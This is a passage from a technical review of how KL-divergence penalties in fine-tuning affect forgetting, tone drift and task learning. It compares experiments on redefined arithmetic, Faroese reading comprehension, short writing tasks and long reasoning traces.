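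Zhao and colleagues also studied what determines how far a behaviour spreads beyond its training system prompt without a penalty. They trained 120 models on four behaviours under fifteen system prompts. A behaviour generally spread further when the model's activations under the training prompt resembled those under its default prompt. The correlation between the distance from the default activations and the behaviour's confinement to the training prompt averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who fine-tunes with a generic system prompt should therefore expect a new style to spread widely.

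Goblins are an easy case because mentions of them can be counted and the original assistant had little reason to mention them. The experiment shows that the penalty can keep a new habit out of other conversations, but it does not measure whether the penalty preserves old habits such as warmth or formality. One of the four behaviours, reasoning in fewer words, is closer to an ordinary change in style, but the tests of the penalty did not include it.

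A model's tone can change noticeably even when its average KL from the original is low. *Would this change your answer? (2026)* describes training Qwen3-8B to predict how its own answers would change if the prompt were different. A full-vocabulary KL penalty on general chat data kept the KL from the original model at 0.03 on held-out conversations and preserved the model's ability to reason before answering. The paper compares this KL to the effect of compressing a model's weights to 4 bits. This suggests that general behaviour changed little, but a noticeable verbal tic can produce an even lower average. Suppose the original assistant gives "goblin" a probability of 0.0001 at one position in a 300-token answer, and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.5. The fine-tuned model would then mention a goblin in half its answers, but if every other prediction stayed the same, the reverse KL would average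 only 0.013 per token.

Researchers already have better ways to measure tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) scored warmth by how much more likely a text is to follow a description of a warm, close relationship. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise a persona from the model's replies, then checked whether it still recognised the persona under adversarial prompts meant to break the role. Verbosity can be measured just by counting words. A limited search found no study that applies any of these measures before and after supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

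A test of the KL penalty would need to separate changes in tone from the other effects of fine-tuning. In one experiment, five models fine-tuned on answers rewritten to sound warmer became less reliable and more sycophantic. But *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compared training on warm rewrites with training on the same conversations without the rewriting, and attributed much of the decline to the change in data rather than the warmer tone. A researcher could train on both the original and the rewritten answers, with and without the penalty, and measure warmth and sycophancy each time.

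## The cost to task learning

A penalty that limits changes in an assistant's values and tone can also interfere with learning the new skill. The model may need more steps to reach the same score, level off at a lower score however long it trains, or never learn the task.

A toy example shows how a penalty can both slow learning and lower the final score. Let a single weight $w$ start at 0, with a task loss of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, gradient descent settles at $1/1.1 = 0.91$ instead of 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, plain training reaches 0.8 after about 160 steps and penalised training after about 192. A tester who looks only at step 160 sees 0.75 instead of 0.80 and can't tell whether more training would close the gap. More training would bring the penalised weight to 0.8, but no amount would bring it to 0.95.

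To separate the costs, a tester has to score both runs at several points until both level off. The three main experiments below score each penalised run only once, at the end of training. This can reveal a lower score at that point, but not whether the model was still improving. A final score equal to the starting score suggests a complete failure to learn, though a slow start would look the same.

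A single score also can't show whether the penalty preserves the original assistant's behavior or just slows every change equally. If a penalty halves both the drift and the task learning, a shorter run without it might have done the same. The useful comparison is how far runs with and without the penalty have drifted once they have learned the task equally well.

### Arithmetic with redefined operators

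Kaczér and colleagues built a dataset called OpSwap to test whether a penalty stops a model from learning tasks that contradict what it already knows. In each example, the model simplifies an arithmetic expression in up to three steps. The operators have their usual meanings in tier 0 and swap meanings in increasingly complicated ways in tiers 1 to 3.

The expression (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 normally equals 10. In tier 3, + means subtract, − means multiply, × means divide and ÷ means add.

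1. The first bracket, 4 + 2, now means 4 minus 2, which is 2.
2. The second bracket, 4 ÷ 2, now means 4 plus 2, which is 6.
3. This leaves 2 × 6 − 2, which means 2 divided by 6, times 2. The answer is 2/3.

In tier 1, where only + and × trade places, the same expression equals 8.

Training was a single pass with a LoRA adapter and $\lambda = 0.1$. The table gives the percentage of sampled answers that exactly matched the correct one, with ten samples per question. The last row is a comparison run with no penalty and 5% ordinary instructions mixed into the training data.

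| Training | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 40.82 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain SFT | 37.00 | 30.00 | 34.30 | 37.68 |
| With the KL penalty | 48.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With ordinary instructions added | 35.90 | 28.52 | 35.10 | 38.17 |

On the altered tiers, the penalised model scored exactly the same as the original. On ordinary arithmetic it did better than both the original and plain SFT, so the penalty did not stop all learning. Mixing in ordinary instructions barely lowered scores on any tier, presumably because those examples don't directly limit how the model reads an arithmetic expression.

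### Why the penalised model learned nothing

The size of the failure is surprising. At the first altered number in the tier 3 example, the dataset has 2 and the original assistant predicts 6. The one-position optimum for forward KL at this weight gives the dataset's token a probability of at least 0.91. With reverse KL, setting $p(y)=\tfrac12$ in the earlier formula gives $\operatorname{logit} r(y) = -2/\lambda = -20$, so the dataset's token keeps a probability above one half unless the original assistant gave it less than about two in a billion. If an answer contained four altered numbers, each with probability 0.91, a model at the forward optimum would still get about 68% of answers right.

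The paper doesn't specify the KL direction or how the code averages the KL, so any explanation of the failure is conjecture. Kaczer (2025) calls the term a "generalized KL divergence penalty" on a poster about the work in progress, but this doesn't settle either point.

The penalty may have been stronger than its weight suggests. If the code averaged the cross-entropy but summed the KL, a 30-token answer would have an effective $\lambda$ of 3, and the forward-KL optimum would give the dataset's token a probability of only about 0.25. But summing should have suppressed the bad advice learned from the Medical dataset even more, since medical answers are presumably longer than arithmetic ones, and the model kept 69% of that advice at the same weight.

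Another possibility is that the run ended too early. Plain SFT reached only 30% to 38%, so it had not mastered the new rules either, and the learning rate fell steadily over the single pass. A model that has not yet learned the rule can only spread its probability over plausible numbers. Suppose it has narrowed the correct answer to twenty equally likely numbers, and the original assistant puts nearly all its probability on one of them, the ordinary answer. The forward optimum then gives the ordinary answer a probability of (0.05 + 0.1)/1.1, or 0.14, and each of the others 0.05/1.1, or 0.045. The ordinary answer is still three times as likely as any other, and an answer with several altered steps would almost never come out right.

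This would explain a score of zero partway through training, but only if the penalty also delayed when the model discovered the rule. Training for several more passes and recording the probability of the correct number at each altered step would show whether the model was learning the rule slowly or not at all. A sweep over $\lambda$ would also help, since the group tried only one weight on this task.

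Kaczér and colleagues conclude that the penalty inhibits learning when a task requires behaviour very different from the original assistant's. The table supports this for only one penalty weight and one length of training, so the model might still have learned the rules under the penalty with a different weight or longer training.

### Questions in Faroese

The group's more realistic test was FoQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model reads a passage and must answer with an excerpt from it. On exact match, the original assistant scored 0%, plain SFT scored 41.60%, and the penalised model, again at $\lambda = 0.1$, scored 44.55%.

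These too are single runs, but the paper also reports five repeats of plain SFT, which averaged 40.68% with a standard deviation of 0.71 points. The penalised score is more than five standard deviations above that average, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gain unless penalised runs vary much more than plain ones. The paper also reports repeats of two other protective methods, both of which beat plain SFT, but no repeats of the KL penalty.

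Kaczér and colleagues chose Faroese because they expected it to require substantial new knowledge. The original model's score of 0% doesn't establish that, because exact match gives no credit for the right phrase inside a longer sentence. The model may have understood some of the passages and answered in the wrong form. The correct words are also in the prompt, so the model can copy them, whereas an OpSwap answer has to replace at least one number, and often several, to which the original model assigns high probability.

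The two results are compatible if the penalty's harm to task learning depends on how strongly the original assistant's predictions conflict with the dataset's answers, not on how unfamiliar the subject is. The original assistant's task score doesn't reliably show how strong this conflict is. It was zero both on Faroese, where the penalty did no harm, and on two altered tiers, where the model learned nothing.

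### Short writing tasks

Riemer and colleagues report that combining the KL penalty with extra training on ordinary web text preserves general knowledge in Qwen models without hindering the new task. They also tested each part separately, which shows the effect of the penalty alone.

The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned on five writing tasks: simplifying a text, replying with empathy, writing a question that a given text answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing a headline. Each task had 1,000 training examples, and each setting was run with seven random seeds.

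The task score was BERTScore, which measures how similar a generated text is to a reference by comparing a language model's representations of their words. The models averaged about 81 before training. Forgetting was the drop in the average score on six general tests, including MMLU (knowledge questions), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). The table shows the runs without web text. Each cell lists forgetting first, then the gain on the task, both in points.

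| Model size | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9.3 / 2.3 | 5.1 / 2.5 | 1.8 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.3 |
| 3B | 14.4 / 2.1 | 6.7 / 2.6 | 0.1 / 1.8 | −0.1 / 0.4 |
| 7B | 17.1 / 2.6 | 9.7 / 2.7 | 1.0 / 2.2 | −0.2 / 1.1 |
| 14B | 20.9 / 2.9 | 11.9 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 1.7 | −0.3 / 1.0 |
| Average | 15.4 / 2.5 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 |

The smallest penalty weight reduced forgetting by 45% and slightly raised the task gain at every model size. This is the best evidence here that the penalty does more than slow learning, because the penalised models learned the task at least as well as those trained without the penalty. A weight of 0.01 removed 92% of the forgetting and kept 72% of the task gain. A weight of 0.1 removed all of the forgetting but kept only 28% of the gain.

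Without web text, no penalty weight both preserved general knowledge and left task learning intact. The only weight that didn't reduce the task gain left more than half of the forgetting in place. With one web example added for each task example, $\lambda = 0.001$ gave 2.8 points of forgetting and a task gain of 2.6, compared with 5.4 and 2.4 for web text without the penalty. The claim that general knowledge survives without harming task learning therefore fits the combination of web text and penalty fairly well.

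The task gains are hard to interpret. Even plain training added only 2.5 points to a starting score of 81, and a BERTScore difference of half a point could come from wording alone. The experiment also lacks a plain run with a lower learning rate or fewer steps. Such a run might have reached the same task score with less forgetting than the plain run in the table, which would make the penalty less impressive.

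### Long reasoning traces

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) report the opposite finding in an appendix to *Towards Continual Learning*. Their method, Subspace Tuning, limits each weight update to the directions in which a weight matrix has the least effect. They tested the KL penalty as the obvious alternative.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. All its weights were fine-tuned on worked reasoning for either science questions or FinQA, a set of numerical questions about company finances. Prior capability is the average score on five tests of graduate-level science, general knowledge, school math, programming and instruction following.

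| Task | λ | Task accuracy | Prior capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | – | – | 78.0 |
| FinQA | 0 | 73.4 | 23.6 |
| FinQA | 0.001 | 73.4 | 23.2 |
| FinQA | 0.01 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| FinQA | 0.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 |
| Science | 0.001 | 81.7 | 62.5 |
| Science | 0.01 | 79.7 | 60.1 |
| Science | 0.1 | 75.9 | 64.3 |

On Science, raising the KL penalty weight $\lambda$ a hundredfold lowered task accuracy by 5.8 points, while prior capability stayed between 60 and 64. On FinQA, a larger weight lowered both scores. Chavan and colleagues conclude that the penalty offers no reliable trade-off between learning and retention.

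The evidence for that is weaker on Science, where the table has no run with $\lambda = 0$. The paper's main results include plain SFT on Science, which scored 77.6 on the task and 55.5 on prior capability. The original assistant's prior capability score there was 81.0, which differs from its score in the table, so the two sets of tests were not identical. Plain SFT lost 25.5 points of prior capability, and the penalised models lost 14 to 18. If these drops are comparable, the penalty would have prevented a substantial part of the forgetting, and at the two smaller weights the model would also have learned the task better than with plain SFT.

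The average also combines abilities that declined by very different amounts. After Science training, the penalised models still solved over 93% of the school math problems, compared with 94.4% for the original model. Most of the loss came from programming, where scores fell from 92.1 to between 51 and 77, and instruction following, where they fell from 85.8 to between 52 and 55.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the model scored 66.0 on FinQA, below the original model's 70.5 in the main experiments, and solved none of the programming problems. The FinQA result is odd because a large enough penalty should bring a model back toward the original, at least on the penalty text. The table gives no measure of variation between runs, so one unstable run could be responsible.

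The way the code computes the KL could also matter. With Schulman's simplest estimator, $k_1$, applied to the dataset's tokens, the penalised loss becomes

$$-\log p_\theta(y)+\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_0(y)} = -(1-\lambda)\log p_\theta(y)+\text{constant},$$

which only shrinks the ordinary loss by the factor $1-\lambda$. That would explain why weights of 0.001 and 0.01 did so little on FinQA, but not the collapse at 0.1. The appendix describes the term only as reverse KL over the response tokens.

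Learning FinQA did not require this much forgetting. Subspace Tuning reached 73.0% on FinQA and 80.1% on Science while keeping prior capability within about two points of the original on both. Chavan and colleagues also tried to restore prior capability after training with a separate KL-based method. On Science, this raised prior capability from 55.5 to 70.3 but lowered task accuracy from 77.6 to 68.4, and on FinQA it recovered no prior capability.

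### Comparing the two findings

Both groups used reverse KL on the task's own answers, with the same three penalty weights. Neither the KL direction nor the choice to reuse the task text can therefore explain why they disagree, but the texts and much else differed.

| | Writing tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5 Instruct, four sizes | Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answers |
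| Weights trained | LoRA adapter, under 0.5% of the model's size | All |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Penalty text | Short replies, paraphrases and headlines | Long worked reasoning |
| Task measure | Similarity to a reference text | Share of correct answers |
| General tests | Six, of which four are multiple choice | Five, all answered in writing |

The choice of general tests probably explains part of the disagreement. A model can usually still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test after its writing habits have changed, but it scores zero on a coding problem if its program does not run. Chavan and colleagues observe that their fine-tuned models often fail to write code that compiles or to follow a requested format, which they could do before.

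The amount of forgetting also varied widely. The Qwen2.5 models lost 15 points on average after plain SFT, while Qwen3-8B lost 54 points when trained on FinQA and gained about three on the FinQA task. The learning rate may have been too high for this dataset. In a separate sweep on FinQA, plain SFT got its highest task scores at a rate of 0.00001, a fifth of the usual setting. After such a collapse, a lower learning rate is worth trying before a stronger penalty, since it may reduce forgetting without lowering task scores.

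The writing tasks are closer to ordinary customisation, such as training on support emails, so they are more relevant to an assistant's character. But both groups measured general skills, and a KL weight that preserves MMLU scores may be too weak, or stronger than necessary, to preserve refusals and stances.

### Why a good predictor need not be a good penalty

The case for penalising KL depends heavily on the finding, described in the first section, that KL on the new task predicts forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) obtained the close fit of $R^2 = 0.96$ in a toy experiment with a small image classifier. The fit was looser, at 0.71, in its language-model experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science and tool use.

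In the toy experiment, a small network first learned to label both digits and items of clothing. It then trained further on digits alone, where any label with the right parity counted as correct. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. Forward KL on the digits predicted forgetting best, followed by reverse KL at 0.93. Measures of weight change did much worse, at 0.34 to 0.58.

None of these runs used a KL penalty. Riemer and colleagues attribute the lower forgetting of reinforcement learning partly to its usual KL term, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one. The KL varied across the runs because the methods, settings and training answers varied. In such runs, a model that has moved far on the task has usually moved far elsewhere too, so developers can use the KL on task text to estimate the change on other text. A penalty acts only on the KL that the developer measures,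 so it can reduce the change on task text while the change on other text stays large. The KL on task text is then no longer a good estimate of the change elsewhere.

The appendix doesn't show whether this happened to Qwen3-8B, because it gives the penalised models' accuracies but not their KL. If their KL on the task was low and they forgot anyway, then KL failed to predict the forgetting, but if it stayed high, the penalty failed to lower it.

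The penalty is also limited by the answers in the dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best result by changing those answers. They calculated which labels would make the classifier fully correct while keeping its KL divergence from the original model as small as possible, then trained on those labels with ordinary SFT. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched the reinforcement learning result.

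An example shows how much more the labels can achieve than a penalty. In it, the original network sees a handwritten 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" 0.199, "0" 0.001 and "9" 0.3. Any even label counts as correct, so the first three are correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the fully correct distribution closest to the original in reverse KL is the original with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Its divergence from the original is the negative logarithm of the probability that the original was correct, here −ln 0.7, or about 0.36.

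If the dataset labels this image "0", a network that fits the label completely has a reverse KL of −ln 0.001, or 6.9. Adding a forward KL penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers this only to 6.0 at the optimum and brings back some of the original's mistakes, so the network is wrong 2.7% of the time. The penalty can't steer the network toward "4" as an equally good answer, because the training loss treats "0" as the only correct one.

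The same formula gives a minimum divergence for any task with checkable answers. To become fully reliable on a question that the original assistant gets right 60% of the time, a model has to diverge by at least −ln 0.6, or 0.51, over the whole answer. If the original gets it right once in 10,000 attempts, the minimum is 9.2. A developer can approach the minimum by sampling answers from the original and training only on the correct ones, if there are any. The original gives almost no correct answers on the altered OpSwap tiers, so a model that learns the new arithmetic has to move far from the original on those expressions, with or without a penalty.
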